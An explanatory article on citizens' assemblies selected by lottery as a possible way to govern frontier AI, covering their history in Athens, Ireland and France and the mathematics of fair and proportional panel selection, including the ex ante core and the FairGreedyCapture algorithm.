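# Citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery for frontier AI: fairness, proportional representation and technical competence

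## How citizens' assemblies are chosen and why frontier AI raises the question

Sortition means choosing the members of a decision-making or advisory body by lottery. Its main modern form is the citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people who hear evidence on a public question, deliberate with the help of facilitators and make recommendations, usually to a government. Organisers arrange the lottery so that the panel broadly resembles the wider community. Assemblies have dealt with abortion, climate policy and town planning. Campaigners and scholars now propose them for frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and for the companies that build them.

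### From Athens to Ireland and France

The ancient Athenians filled most public offices by lot and considered elections oligarchic. They used the lottery to choose the Council of 500, most magistrates and the court juries, which typically had 501 members. They drew lots with the kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots for citizens' tokens. Each tribe's tokens went in a separate column, so every row held one man from each tribe, and the colour of a die then determined whether the whole row would serve. Only men who had volunteered were entered in the draw. The Athenians did not trust the lottery to choose their generals, whom they elected, and Socrates doubted that people picked at random knew enough to govern.

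Venice and Florence later mixed lotteries with nominations and votes, partly to keep factions from capturing offices. The founders of the American and French republics chose elections and hardly discussed lotteries. Selection by lottery survived mainly in court juries.

The revival of selection by lottery began in the 1980s and sped up after 2010. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, had counted 733 deliberative panels by October 2023, according to *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes such panels. In Germany, 58 panels started or finished in 2025, down from a peak of 76 in 2022, according to the *2025 review* (2026) by the website Bürgerrat.

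Advocates cite Ireland most often because recommendations there led to changes to the constitution. The Irish Convention on the Constitution, which met from December 2012 to February 2014, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. It gave nearly every topic a single weekend. 79% of the Convention voted to allow same-sex marriage, according to a March 2017 information note for members of its successor, the Citizens' Assembly. In May 2015, 62% of voters approved the change. The Assembly had 99 citizens and a chair, and it spent five of its twelve weekends on the Eighth Amendment, which recognised the right to life of the unborn. Carnegie UK's *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland* (2026) describes how members questioned lawyers, doctors, advocacy groups and people with personal experience of the issue. The members recommended giving parliament the power to legislate on abortion, and 66% of voters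 approved an amendment to that effect in May 2018.

Neither Irish body could change anything by itself. The Convention made 38 recommendations, 18 of which required a constitutional amendment. Parliament and the government decided which of those 18 went to the voters, and only two did in May 2015.

A less successful example is France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which President Emmanuel Macron announced in 2019 in response to the Yellow Vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members had to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to submit their proposals "sans filtre" (without filter) to a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct regulation, according to CESE (2019), the French advisory council that organised the convention. The members approved 149 proposals and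 Macron accepted 146 of them, but the climate bill that followed left out many of the central ones, and many members gave it a failing grade.

### The course of an assembly

Most assemblies follow a similar process. A public authority sets the question, and the organisers send out invitations at random, then draw the members from those who volunteer. The members learn about the subject, deliberate and write recommendations, and the authority responds. In their 2020 report for the OECD, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found this two-stage draw in 59% of the processes they studied. For a national assembly, organisers may send about 30,000 invitations in the first round.

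The population is the n people the assembly should represent, the pool is those who volunteer after an invitation, and the panel is the k people who take seats. When British Columbia convened an assembly on its voting system in 2004, the government sent 23,034 letters and 1,715 people volunteered, about 7%. From this pool the organisers drew 158 members. That response rate is high by current standards. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical rates at between 2 and 5%.

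France has recruited assembly members by telephone rather than by letter. For its climate convention, a polling company generated telephone numbers at random, 85% of them mobile, and contacted about 255,000 people to fill 150 seats, according to the Citizens' Convention on Climate's *How are the participants selected?*. France used random telephone numbers again in 2025 to find 130 members for a convention on children's daily schedules, according to CESE's *Lancement du tirage au sort pour la Convention citoyenne* (2025). Every method depends on a list or network that misses some people. Ireland's members, for instance, had to be on the electoral register, and such registers leave out many residents without citizenship or a permanent address.

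The processes in the OECD's data averaged 3.7 full meeting days over 6.6 weeks, and about half needed at least twelve weeks of preparation before the first session. Experts presented and answered questions in 79% of cases, but members could request more information or speakers of their own choosing in only 35%, which matters for any subject where the choice of experts is contested.

Nearly all assemblies are advisory. The authority owes them a reasoned reply but may reject their recommendations. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found information on the outcome for 55 of the roughly 280 processes then in the OECD's database. In about three quarters of those 55, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in six they carried out none. These figures may overstate how often authorities follow recommendations, because governments that acted on a report have more reason to keep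 track of it than governments that shelved one.

### Equal chances and a mirror of the population

In uniform selection, or the plain lottery, every possible panel of size k is equally likely. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, give two reasons for its appeal. Each person in a population of n has the same chance of a seat, k/n, which this literature calls fairness. The panel also mirrors the population in expectation, so if women make up 48% of the population, they make up 48% of the panel on average.

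Neither property determines the makeup of any one panel. Suppose a two-seat panel is drawn from four people, of whom A and B have a university degree and C and D do not. Here are three ways to run the lottery.

| Lottery | Possible panels, all equally likely | Each person's chance | Graduates on average | Graduates on the actual panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD | 1/2 | 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
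| One person from each group | AC, AD, BC, BD | 1/2 | 1 | always 1 |
| Coin toss between the groups | AB, CD | 1/2 | 1 | 0 or 2 |

All three lotteries are perfectly fair and seat one graduate on average, but the coin toss never produces a balanced panel, and the plain lottery fails to produce one a third of the time. The literature calls a guarantee ex ante if it holds on average, before the draw, and ex post if it holds for every panel the lottery can produce. Balance between graduates and others holds ex ante in every row of the table, but ex post only where the organisers take one person from each group.

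Larger panels make unrepresentative draws less likely, but some imbalance remains common. Suppose that half of a large population has a degree and a plain lottery fills 40 seats. An all-graduate panel, a possibility Ebadian and Micha mention, has a probability of about one in a trillion. But in roughly 15% of draws, either graduates or non-graduates get at least 25 seats. Small groups fare worse, since a group that makes up 5% of the population gets no seat in about 13% of draws.

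Organisers have long used stratified sampling to prevent this. They divide the population into non-overlapping groups and draw from each in proportion to its size, as in the second row of the table. The kleroterion, with its column for each tribe, did much the same. Stratified sampling works well for one or two characteristics, but with more, the groups can soon outnumber the seats. The French climate convention sorted people by two genders, six age groups and six levels of education, which makes 72 combinations. Including the thirteen regions of metropolitan France raises the total to 936, for 150 seats.

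Most organisers therefore set quotas, a minimum and maximum number of seats for people with a given characteristic, and apply them to each characteristic separately. Flanigan and colleagues give the example of a 40-person panel that must contain between 19 and 21 women. If half the population is female, a plain lottery would meet this quota in only about 36% of draws, so quotas constrain the lottery considerably. A panel that meets its quotas can still leave some groups out. Ebadian and Micha point out that a panel can meet a joint quota for gender and race, and another for income, and still have no high-income black women.

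Quotas also conflict with equal chances of selection. Graduates accept invitations more often, so the pool usually contains too many of them, and meeting the quota for non-graduates requires giving each non-graduate in the pool a higher chance of selection than each graduate. Flanigan and colleagues developed algorithms that make the chances as equal as the quotas allow, and organisers in many countries now use them. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) observe in *Maximally Random Sortition* that the theorists who praise sortition mostly have in mind a draw straight from the population, which real assemblies cannot carry out because so many people decline.

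Ebadian and Micha also start from that ideal draw. They define proportional representation by a condition called the core, which covers every possible group without listing them in advance. They prove that the plain lottery meets this condition ex ante up to a factor of 4.

### Who decides about frontier AI

At the end of 2026, the companies that build frontier AI, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, largely decide for themselves what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Outside evaluators have begun to get more access, but the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang object to this arrangement in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026).

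Some leaders of AI companies say development is going too fast. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement and promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown. The United States and China are best able to bring one about, but each has reason to fear that the other would gain an advantage if it held back.

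The public can influence frontier AI only indirectly, by voting for a government that may regulate the companies and by buying or refusing their products. Landemore and Tang want the public to have a more direct role through a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by several research and participation groups, wants to put citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. An assembly on a much narrower question has already met in Snohomish County, Washington State, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

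Frontier AI is less clearly suited to a citizens' assembly than marriage or abortion was. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a checklist by Julie Pratt for the Kettering Foundation, an American institute that studies democracy. Under this checklist, an issue is suitable for public deliberation when people must make a choice, no answer is clearly right and officials need the public's judgement as well as the experts'. Issues that are solely technical or need an immediate response are unsuitable.

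Frontier AI raises questions about both values and technical facts. How much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for faster medical research is a question of values, and engineers have no special claim to answer it. Whether a particular safety test would detect a model that hides its abilities is a technical question, and a wrong answer could cause serious harm. Timing is also a difficulty, because companies release new frontier models every few months and an assembly can need three months of preparation before its members first meet.

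Assemblies also raise a question of legitimacy. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė doubt that unelected people should issue recommendations that bind a government, since elected decision-makers have to answer for the result. This was hardly a problem in Ireland, where voters had the final say on both amendments. But no electorate has the final say when a company in California makes a decision that affects people in Kenya or Japan, and there is no register of the world's population from which to draw a panel.

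People who take the idea of an assembly on frontier AI seriously therefore disagree about how to draw the panel and how much authority to give it. They disagree about which population to draw from, and about whether equal chances of selection are enough or organisers should also ensure that every possible panel is proportional. The panel's authority could range from giving advice that a company is free to ignore to making a binding decision on whether the company may train its next model.

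## Why a plain lottery is proportional in expectation

Even the coin toss between graduates and non-graduates gives each group its share of seats on average, so that property alone is a weak argument for the plain lottery. Ebadian and Micha apply a stricter test, which counts the people whom an alternative panel would represent much better. They prove that under a plain lottery this number is low on average for any given alternative, whereas the coin toss can fail the test badly.

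### Distances between people

Ebadian and Micha assume that a representation metric exists, which gives every pair of people i and j a distance d(i, j). A small distance means that each can represent the other well. Distances are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from i to j through a third person is never shorter than going directly. Organisers could calculate distances from age, income, education or whatever else matters for the topic. A 30-year-old single Black woman on a low income would be fairly close to a 35-year-old married Black woman on a medium income, although strict categories would separate them.

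Ebadian and Micha measure how well a panel represents a person by the q-cost, the person's distance to the q-th closest panel member. This is the distance to the closest member when q is 1, and to the most distant member when q equals the panel size k.

In their example, a 40-year-old judges panels by age. One panel has two 40-year-olds, a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old, and another has two 30-year-olds and two 50-year-olds. The average distance is ten years for both panels. With q = 2 the first panel is better, because its second-closest member is 0 years away and the other panel's is 10. With q = 3 the second panel is better, because its third-closest member is 10 years away and the first panel's is 20.

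So a lot depends on q, which has no obviously right value. A woman may want a few women on the panel without minding who fills the other seats, which suggests a low q. *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?* (Ebadian, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a panel votes, people may want a majority of members who resemble them, which requires a q above k/2.

### The core

A panel of k members drawn from n people has one seat for every n/k people, so a panel of 40 drawn from 1,000 has one seat for every 25. A panel is in the core if no group could use its proportional share of seats to choose members who represent everyone in the group better than the panel does.

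To test a panel P, take any rival panel P′, which may be smaller than P, and count the people who would gain from the switch by more than a chosen factor α. Ebadian and Micha call the result the preference count. Writing c(i, P) for the q-cost of person i under panel P, it is:

V(P, P′, α) = the number of people i for whom c(i, P) > α · c(i, P′)

The panel P is in the core, up to the approximation factor α, if every rival P′ satisfies

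V(P, P′, α) < |P′| · n/k

where |P′| is the number of people on the rival panel. In the population of 1,000, a rival with one member defeats the panel if 25 people would gain, and a rival with four members needs 100. The factor α excludes small grievances. At α = 1 any improvement counts, while at α = 4 a person counts only if the rival would reduce their cost to less than a quarter.

Economists have an older formulation of this in terms of taxes. Everyone has one dollar, and each seat costs n/k dollars. A rival panel wins if the people who prefer it can together afford its seats.

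### When no panel is in the core

Sometimes every possible panel loses to some rival. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which six voters choose three of six candidates, and each voter cares only about their favourite among the winners. Three voters rank candidates a, b and c above the rest, in the orders abc, bca and cab. The other three do the same with d, e and f. Three seats don't divide evenly between two camps, so one camp gets at most one seat. Suppose it is the first camp, and a gets the seat. The voters with the orders bca and cab both prefer c. Two of six voters are entitled to one of three seats, so these two can defeat the committee by backing c. The same thing happens if b or c gets the seat.

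Cheng and colleagues propose choosing the committee by lottery and applying the test to the average. They call a lottery stable if, for every rival committee, the expected number of voters who prefer the rival is below the number the rival needs. In the example, one could toss a coin to decide which camp gets two seats, then fill each camp's seats at random. On average, two-thirds of a voter would prefer a rival committee of c alone, fewer than the two it needs. Cheng and colleagues prove that a stable lottery always exists, whether voters rank the candidates or approve as many as they like.

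The exact core can also be empty in metric settings. Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, applied the core to these settings for q = 1. They found populations in which no panel achieves a factor below 2, and a method, Greedy Capture, that always produces a panel within a factor of 1 + √2 (about 2.41). If the candidates need not include the people they represent, the lower limit is now 2.1508, according to *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2026).

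*Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) settles the best possible factor when anyone may serve, as in sortition. A panel within a factor of 2 always exists, and no smaller factor works for every population. ChatGPT produced the proof after failing on the general problem and then solving the version with a single seat. But the result concerns one carefully chosen panel and leaves open what a lottery with equal chances can achieve.

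Approval-based committee elections turned out differently. In these elections voters name all the candidates they approve and want as many of them as possible on the committee. Whether the core could be empty there was a central open problem until September 2026, when Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that it never is. They show how to find a committee that satisfies the following payment scheme:

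- Each voter has a budget of 1, pays some of it to approved winners and keeps the rest as a reserve, which must be at least as large as any single payment.
- No winner receives more than n/k in total.
- The supporters of any losing candidate have less than n/k in reserve between them.

Suppose a group prefers a rival committee. Let its members keep paying any approved winners who are also on the rival committee, and pay their full reserve to each approved newcomer. Every member approves more people on the rival committee than on the actual one, so each would pay at least their whole budget of 1, and the group's total would be at least its number of members. But the rival committee's members must receive less than |P′| · n/k in total, so the group has fewer than |P′| · n/k people, too few to claim |P′| seats. A version of the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker, confirms that such a committee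 always exists.

This doesn't help when a panel is judged by q-cost, because each person then wants a few close representatives rather than as many acceptable ones as possible. The counterexamples for metric settings still apply.

### The ex ante core

Ebadian and Micha adapt the stable lottery to sortition, where the candidates are the population itself and everyone must have the same chance of a seat. A lottery is in the ex ante core, up to a factor α, if every rival panel P′ satisfies

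E[V(P, P′, α)] < |P′| · n/k

where E is the average over all the panels P that the lottery can draw. Both sides of the inequality are numbers of people.

The coin toss shows that fairness alone doesn't ensure this. Suppose 1,000 people form two equal halves, with distance 0 within each half and distance 1 between them, and a coin toss decides which half fills all 40 seats. Let q = 1, and consider a rival panel of one person from the first half. Whenever the second half wins the toss, all 500 people in the first half would gain from the rival panel. This happens half the time, so 250 people would gain on average, ten times the limit of 25. A larger α doesn't help, because the rival panel would cut their distance to the nearest panel member from 1 to 0.

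### The proof for a factor of 4

Ebadian and Micha prove in Theorem 4 that the plain lottery is in the ex ante core up to a factor of 4, for every q from 1 to k. The proof takes an arbitrary rival panel P′ and bounds the expected number of objectors, the people whose q-cost under the drawn panel is more than four times their q-cost under P′. P′ needs at least q members, since otherwise nobody has a q-th closest member.

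The first step sorts the population into clusters based on overlapping representatives. The first anchor is the person with the lowest q-cost under P′, and their cluster contains everyone whose q closest members of P′ include at least one of the anchor's q closest. The next anchor is the person with the lowest q-cost among those left over, and the process repeats until everyone has a cluster. No two anchors share any of their q closest representatives, because otherwise the later anchor would already belong to the earlier one's cluster. Each anchor therefore has q members of P′ that no other anchor has, so there are at most |P′|/q clusters.

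Every person i in a cluster is within twice their own q-cost of the anchor, because i and the anchor share a representative r. The distance from i to r is at most i's q-cost, and the distance from r to the anchor is at most the anchor's q-cost, which is no higher than i's. The bound follows from the triangle inequality.

Now suppose we line up the cluster by distance from the anchor. Person i is within twice i's q-cost of the anchor, and everyone ahead of i is at least as close to it. By the triangle inequality, everyone ahead of i is therefore within four times i's q-cost of i. If i is in position j, the first j people in line are all within this distance, so i doesn't object if the lottery seats at least q of them.

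**Counting the draws.** The person in position j can object only if the lottery seats fewer than q of the first j people. Write (n choose k) for the number of different panels of k that n people can form. The probability that the lottery seats exactly r of the first j people is

(j choose r) · (n − j choose k − r) / (n choose k)

To bound the expected number of objectors in a cluster, the proof sums these probabilities over every r from 0 to q − 1 and every position j. The Chu–Vandermonde identity gives the sum over positions. For any r from 0 to k, summing (j choose r) · (n − j choose k − r) over all j from 0 to n gives (n + 1 choose k + 1).

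We can see why by counting the ways to choose k + 1 items from a row of n + 1. If the (r + 1)th chosen item is in position j + 1, then r of the j items before it and k − r of the n − j items after it are also chosen. Each selection has exactly one (r + 1)th item, so adding up the number of selections for each possible position of that item counts every selection once.

Dividing by (n choose k) leaves (n + 1)/(k + 1) for each value of r. There are q such values, so a cluster has at most q · (n + 1)/(k + 1) objectors on average. Multiplying by the maximum of |P′|/q clusters removes q:

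E[V(P, P′, 4)] ≤ |P′| · (n + 1)/(k + 1) < |P′| · n/k

The last step holds whenever the panel is smaller than the population.

A more intuitive way to derive (n + 1)/(k + 1) is to imagine the whole population lined up in any order. If you walk along the line, that is the average position of the first panel member you meet. With 1,000 people and 40 seats, it is 1,001/41, or about 24.4. The qth panel member is, on average, q times as far along. The people who may object are those near the front of a cluster, before the qth panel member, and on average there are too few of them to claim q seats.

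### The price of equal chances

Theorem 5 shows that no other fair lottery can do much better. For any q below k and a population of at least 2k²/(k − q) people, there is a metric under which every fair lottery fails at any factor below 2. With k = 40 seats, the minimum population is 83 people for q = 1 and 3,200 for q = 39.

The metric behind this result is a star. Take q = 1, with one person in the centre and 999 at the points. The person in the centre is at distance 1 from everyone else, and people at different points are at distance 2 from each other. The central person is a good compromise representative, but a fair lottery seats them in only 4% of draws. In the other 96%, all 40 members come from the points. The 959 people at the points without a seat would then halve their distance if the central person represented them, and the central person would gain too. On average, at least 921.6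 people would therefore object at any factor below 2, while the limit is 25. For higher values of q, Ebadian and Micha put q people in the centre.

A lottery that didn't have to give everyone an equal chance could seat the central person every time, so the loss comes from requiring equal chances rather than from randomness. The best factor any fair lottery can guarantee is between 2 and 4, so the plain lottery's factor of 4 is at most twice the best possible. Ebadian and Micha leave the exact value open.

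At q = k the plain lottery is in the exact ex ante core, but this is a weak guarantee. A rival panel must then have k members, so the limit on its expected support is the whole population, and it could reach that limit only if everyone preferred it in every draw. That can't happen, because the plain lottery sometimes draws the rival itself, and then nobody prefers the rival to the panel drawn.

Whether a factor of 4 is demanding depends on the metric. If every two people are between 1 and 4 units apart and q is at least 2, no rival can reduce anyone's cost by more than a factor of 4, so every lottery passes. The theorem guarantees more when some people are very close to each other and far from everyone else.

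### A group of 100 in a population of 1,000

Suppose a population of 1,000 has a panel of 40, or one seat for every 25 people. The population consists of two groups, one of 100 people and one of 900. People are at distance 0 from members of their own group and distance 1 from members of the other. The smaller group's proportional share is four seats.

For q = 1, a member of the group has a cost of 0 if at least one of the 100 is on the panel, and a cost of 1 otherwise. When the group has no seat, a rival panel with one member of the group would reduce the cost from 1 to 0 for all 100, so all 100 object. The probability that the group has no seat is (900 choose 40)/(1,000 choose 40), or 1.35%. The expected number of objectors is therefore 1.35, below the limit of 25.

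For q = 4, the group needs four seats. It gets none in 1.35% of draws, one in 6.28%, two in 14.07% and three in 20.23%, so it falls short in 41.9% of draws. The expected number of objectors is about 42, below the limit of 100.

| q, the number of seats the group needs | Draws in which it gets fewer | Expected objectors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35% | 1.35 | 25 |
| 2 | 7.63% | 7.6 | 50 |
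| 3 | 21.7% | 21.7 | 75 |
| 4 | 41.9% | 41.9 | 100 |

The other 900 people add practically nothing to these figures, since a panel with fewer than four of them is almost impossible.

The plain lottery passes comfortably even though the group gets less than its share in about two draws out of five, because the ex ante core averages over good and bad draws. At q = 1, all 100 people object in a bad draw, which is four times the limit, but none object in the other draws. At q = 4, bad draws affect the result even less, because the limit rises to 100, the size of the whole group, which could exceed it only by falling short in every draw.

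Requiring the bound to hold for every q makes it a stronger test. Imagine a fair lottery that gives the group all 40 seats in 10% of draws and none in the rest. The group would have 90 objectors on average at both q = 4 and q = 1. This is under the limit of 100 at q = 4 but over the limit of 25 at q = 1, so the lottery fails.

Another reason is that the test fixes the rival panel before the draw. Suppose the 1,000 people instead form 40 groups of 25, again with distance 0 within each group and 1 between groups. Each group deserves one seat, but the plain lottery gives any particular group no seat in 35.6% of draws. A rival from that group therefore attracts 8.9 objectors on average, well below 25. But in a typical draw about 14 of the 40 groups have no seat, and each of these groups could defeat the panel. The plain lottery therefore passes the test even though nearly all of its panels are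 outside the core.

*Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (Song and Nguyen, 2026) raises a related objection to stable lotteries. Because stability holds only on average, a stable lottery may leave some voters underrepresented in every draw. The plain lottery avoids this because it can draw any panel, but it doesn't ensure that each person is well represented in most draws.

Song and Nguyen propose a lottery in which every outcome satisfies a weaker core condition for some of the voters, and each voter has at least a minimum probability of being one of them. They can guarantee a minimum of 63% if a group must be twice the usual size to claim a seat, and 95% if it must be four times the usual size. Designing such a lottery requires knowing the voters' preferences.

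The example also shows a weakness of the core. At q = 1, a group entitled to four seats has no complaint once it has one seat. Ebadian and Micha acknowledge this drawback, which other researchers had already noted. At q = 5, the group has no claim, because five seats require 125 people.

### A guarantee that needs no data

The main advantage of the plain lottery is that organisers can run it without knowing any distances or choosing a value of q. The proof works for any distances that are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, so the bound holds for every metric and every q at once. As Ebadian and Micha put it in a later version of the paper, it is enough that a suitable metric exists, even if nobody can write it down.

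This matters because the most relevant similarities between people may be hard to observe. Organisers can check someone's age or gender, but they can't easily check how that person would divide a public budget. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) studies the plain lottery for this reason. Organisers of an assembly on AI may disagree about whether people are better represented by someone with the same occupation or someone with the same attitude to risk. They don't have to settle this before the draw, because the bound holds either way. Since no personal characteristic affects the draw, nobody can improve their chances by misreporting one.

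Methods that make every panel proportional, including the one Ebadian and Micha designed, give up this advantage because they need to know the distances.

The guarantee applies to only one metric at a time, with a single distance between any two people. It doesn't cover a population in which people judge for themselves who resembles them, so that i might feel close to j while j feels far from i. It also requires a draw from the whole population, which is impossible when most people decline the invitation.

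### Adding up everyone's distances

The core is based on how many people have a complaint. Ebadian and colleagues instead evaluate lotteries by the sum of everyone's q-costs. They divide the lowest total that any panel achieves by the lottery's expected total, so a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible.

For q above k/2, the plain lottery always scores at least ½ · (k − q + 1)/k. With 40 seats, this minimum is 25% at q = 21 and falls to 1.25% at q = 40. For q up to k/2, no fair lottery guarantees a score above 0. The same is true of unequal lotteries if everyone's chance is somewhat higher than q/n.

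To see why, suppose 999 people are identical and one outlier is very far from them. With q = 1, a panel that includes the outlier and at least one of the others has a total cost of 0. A fair lottery with 40 seats leaves the outlier out in 96% of draws, so its expected total cost is positive and its score is 0. In the core test, the outlier is only one objector, and a seat requires 25.

The panel with the lowest total can be very unrepresentative. Ebadian and Micha give an example with three seats and q = 1, in which two people are infinitely far from everyone else, and the rest of the population forms two equal groups at distance 10 from each other. The panel with the lowest total seats those two people and one member of one group, so almost half the population has no representative. A low score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a lottery is disproportionate.

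The worst cases also seem to be unusual. When Ebadian and colleagues used two demographic datasets to calculate distances, the plain lottery scored above 55% for every q above k/2, and it did well on average for lower values too. They also designed an algorithm guaranteed to score at least 1/(q + 1) for every q, but it ensures each person only a q/n chance of a seat. With 40 seats and q = 1, that is one-fortieth of the chance a fair lottery gives.

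### From the panel to its decisions

A proportional panel could still make decisions that suit the population badly. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, study this by adding the policy options to the metric, so that each person is at some distance from each option. They assume the panel chooses the option with the lowest total distance to its own members. They then compare that option's expected total distance to the whole population with the lowest total any option could achieve. The distortion is the worst-case ratio of the first to the second, and 1 is ideal.

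Any fair lottery has a distortion of at most 3 − 2k/n, which is 2.92 for 40 seats and 1,000 people. The distortion of a fixed panel chosen without any randomness can reach nearly 5 − 12k/(n + 2k), or about 4.56 for the same numbers. This is because the people left out of a fixed panel have no chance of selection, and the options may suit only those on it.

The plain lottery does better when there are few options. To get within a factor of 1 + ε of the best option on average, its panel must grow in proportion to ln(m/ε)/ε², where m is the number of options. The panel size doesn't depend on the population, so a country needs no larger a panel than a city. Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that no other lottery can make the required panel size grow much more slowly.

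But the constants in the proof are too large to justify the panel sizes that organisers use. With two options, the proof requires almost 10,000 members to guarantee a result within 10% of the best, and 72 to guarantee one within a factor of 2. The proof shows only that these sizes are sufficient, so real panels may do much better than it guarantees. In tests on survey data from Austria and the United States, with panels of up to 40, the plain lottery's distortion quickly approached 1 as the panel grew.

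Real panels may not find the best option for their own members, either because they run out of time or because some members act strategically. Brustle and colleagues therefore allow for imperfect decisions. In one of their models, a panel divides a budget among several projects. If the panel is large enough and no group on it has a justified complaint about the division, then with high probability no group in the population has one either, up to a small margin. The required panel size depends on the number of projects and the margin, again not on the size of the population.

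## How to make every panel proportional

An ex ante guarantee holds only on average over all the panels a lottery could produce, but a citizens' assembly usually meets once. If its panel leaves out a tenth of the population, those people gain nothing from the other panels that might have been drawn. They have good reason to distrust the recommendations, and a government that dislikes the recommendations has an easy excuse to ignore them. This is the best argument for constraining the lottery so that every possible panel is proportional.

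Ebadian and Micha prove that organisers can make every panel approximately proportional and still give everyone the same chance of a seat. Their algorithm, FairGreedyCapture, selects a panel of k from n people, each with probability exactly k/n, and every panel it can produce is in the core up to a factor of 6. To use it, organisers must know the distances between people.

### Bad panels under the plain lottery

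Theorem 1 of their paper shows that for any q below k, the plain lottery has no ex post guarantee at any factor. It applies to populations of at least k² people, which is 1,600 for a panel of 40.

To prove it, suppose the population is divided into groups A and B, with distance 0 within each group and distance 1 between them. Let B have q · n/k people, rounded up, which is just enough to claim q seats. A still has at least k people, so the plain lottery will sometimes fill the whole panel from A. Everyone in B then has a q-cost of 1, which a rival panel of q people from B would reduce to 0. Since 1 is greater than α · 0 for any α, everyone in B objects, and B is large enough for the objection to succeed.

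At q = k, by contrast, every panel is in the core up to a factor of 2. A rival panel then needs the support of the whole population. If D is the distance between the two people farthest apart, any member of the rival panel is at least D/2 from one of them, so that person's cost under the rival is at least D/2. No one's cost exceeds D under any panel, so the rival can't reduce that person's cost by more than a factor of 2.

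Theorem 1 matters even when an all-A panel is extremely unlikely, because any panel with fewer than q members of B leaves the rest of B with a cost of 1. Such panels are common. Even a group that deserves exactly 20 of 40 seats gets fewer in 44% of draws from a large population.

### Averaging distances instead of objections

A defender of the plain lottery could reply that averages are enough, since nobody can expect to win every draw. This reply depends on what one averages. The ex ante core averages the number of objectors. Ebadian and Micha also consider averaging each person's q-cost. A lottery fails this version of the test, at a factor α, if some group S could use its share of seats to choose a panel P′ such that

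E[c(i, P)] > α · c(i, P′) for everyone i in S

where c(i, P) is again the q-cost of person i under panel P. The plain lottery fails at every α, for the same two groups. Members of B sometimes have a cost of 1, so their average cost is positive, while a panel of their own would reduce it to 0. So the plain lottery's guarantee depends on averaging objections rather than distances.

The failure is less alarming than it sounds. For a group of 100 in a population of 1,000, with 40 seats and q = 1, the average cost is only 0.0135, but that is still infinitely many times a cost of 0. In an earlier draft, Ebadian and Micha concede that this result, too, depends entirely on a bad panel being possible, however unlikely it may be.

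Making every panel proportional doesn't automatically solve the problem of average distances either. Suppose 25 people deserve one seat between them. They form three groups of eight, at distance 2 from each other, with one person in the middle at distance 1 from everyone else. The rest of the population is very far away. If a lottery gives the seat to each group of eight a third of the time, every panel is in the core, because the group with the seat never objects and the other 17 people are too few to claim a seat. But the members of the three groups are 4/3 away from their representative on average, and all 25 people would be better off with the person in the middle. The version of FairGreedyCapture in the earlier draft passes both tests, with a factor of 6 for average distances.

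### How FairGreedyCapture works

The algorithm builds on Greedy Capture, which Chen, Fain and colleagues designed for q = 1. Greedy Capture grows a ball around every person at the same rate, where a ball of radius δ contains everyone within distance δ of its centre. As soon as a ball contains n/k people, Greedy Capture seats the person at the centre and removes the others from consideration. It produces a single fixed panel, so most people have no chance of a seat, and the panel may have fewer than k members.

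FairGreedyCapture replaces the count of people with a count of probability:

1. Each person starts with a probability of k/n, so the whole population holds a total of k.
2. A ball grows around every person at the same rate.
3. When the people in a ball hold at least 1 in unused probability, the ball opens and takes exactly 1 from them. If someone has some probability left over, it remains available to later balls.
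4. This continues until nobody has any probability left. At that point, exactly k balls have opened.
5. The algorithm draws one panel member from each ball.

In the last step, the algorithm can't draw from each ball independently. A person can contribute probability to several balls, so independent draws could pick the same person twice and leave a seat empty.

The solution uses a theorem by the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff. The probabilities form a table with a row for each ball and a column for each person, where each cell shows how much probability the ball took from that person. Every row adds up to 1 and every column to k/n. The algorithm adds n − k dummy rows with 1/n in every cell, which makes the table square and brings every column up to 1. Birkhoff's theorem shows that any such table is a weighted average of one-to-one assignments of people to rows. The algorithm picks one of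 these assignments with probability equal to its weight, and seats the people assigned to the balls' rows. Nobody can be seated twice, and because the weighted average reproduces the original table, everyone's chance is still k/n. A computer can find the assignments efficiently, and it needs at most n² − n + 2 of them.

### Seven people and two seats

Suppose we are choosing a panel of two from seven people aged 20, 22, 25, 30, 50, 60 and 70, and distance is the difference in age. Each person starts with a probability of 2/7, so a ball can open only when it contains a total probability of 1, equivalent to three and a half people's starting probabilities.

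At a radius of 5 years, the ball around the 25-year-old contains the four youngest people, whose probabilities add up to 8/7. The ball opens and uses up 1 of this probability. Suppose that includes all of the probability of the people aged 20, 22 and 25, and half of the 30-year-old's. The remaining probability adds up to exactly 1, so the next ball has to contain everyone who still has some. The first ball to do so is the one around the 50-year-old, at a radius of 20 years.

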